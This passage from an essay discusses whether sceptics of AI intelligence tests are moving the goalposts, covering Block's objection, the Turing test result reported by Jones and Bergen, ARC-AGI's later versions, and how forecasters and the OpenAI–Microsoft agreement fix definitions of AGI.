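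When a system passes one of these tests, sceptics often propose a harder one, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if the sceptics decided in advance that machines don't think and reject any test that suggests otherwise, but not if they changed their view of the test because they expected a system that passed to have other abilities and found that it didn't. The date of an objection can help to tell these cases apart. Block published his more than forty years before Jones and Bergen's experiment, so people who raise it now didn't invent it to dismiss the result.

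Block also answered the objection that he was merely redefining "intelligent". He imagined a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. When we learn how Jones does it, we stop calling him a genius, but we don't change what "genius" means, because we already knew that a performance can mislead us about the ability behind it.

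Changing what counts as a pass is harder to defend. In a discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued against saying that AI has passed until it meets further conditions. Turing left many details open, such as whether the interrogators should be experts, so critics can reasonably ask for a stricter version if they say what result would satisfy them. But the models did pass the test that Jones and Bergen described in advance. It is clearer to accept this and deny that passing shows intelligence. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark for machine intelligence, which would not change the earlier result.

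The ARC Prize Foundation has a good defence for the third version of its benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) set out the plan for it in January 2026, when the winning competition score on the second version was still 24%, so the Foundation wasn't replacing a test that had already been beaten. The Foundation's reason, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable as developers expand their training data to target them.

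The fourth version, planned for early 2027, is more open to the charge. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas. The earlier versions were meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. If most people can't do the new tasks either, a system that fails them may still be as capable as an ordinary person, and the benchmark would no longer measure the gap the Foundation intended it to.

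### The case for fixed definitions

Forecasters have a strong reason to keep even a flawed definition. If Metaculus raised its MMLU threshold once models had reached it, nobody could say whether the people who forecast the original question had been right. A fixed question also lets forecasters see how their expectations have changed over time. The ARC Prize Foundation gets much of this benefit by numbering the versions of its benchmark, so a score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 keeps its meaning when later versions appear.

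Contracts need fixed definitions even more, because money depends on them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that would be hard to enforce. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that Astra's puzzle scores don't show whether it meets this definition, and that OpenAI published no GDPval result for it. A GDPval score might not have settled this either, because results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which both measure paid work, differ widely.

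OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to the technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had privately tied AGI to systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits. As a measure of intelligence, this is nearly as arbitrary as hage. A narrow system could qualify by selling enough advertising, while a far more capable one might never qualify if OpenAI gave it away. But accountants can check a profit figure, and the companies need a condition that both can verify in case of a legal dispute.

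In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can consider evidence other than profit, such as whether a system can learn unfamiliar work. However, neither company can be sure beforehand what the panel will decide, and a panel with different members might decide differently.
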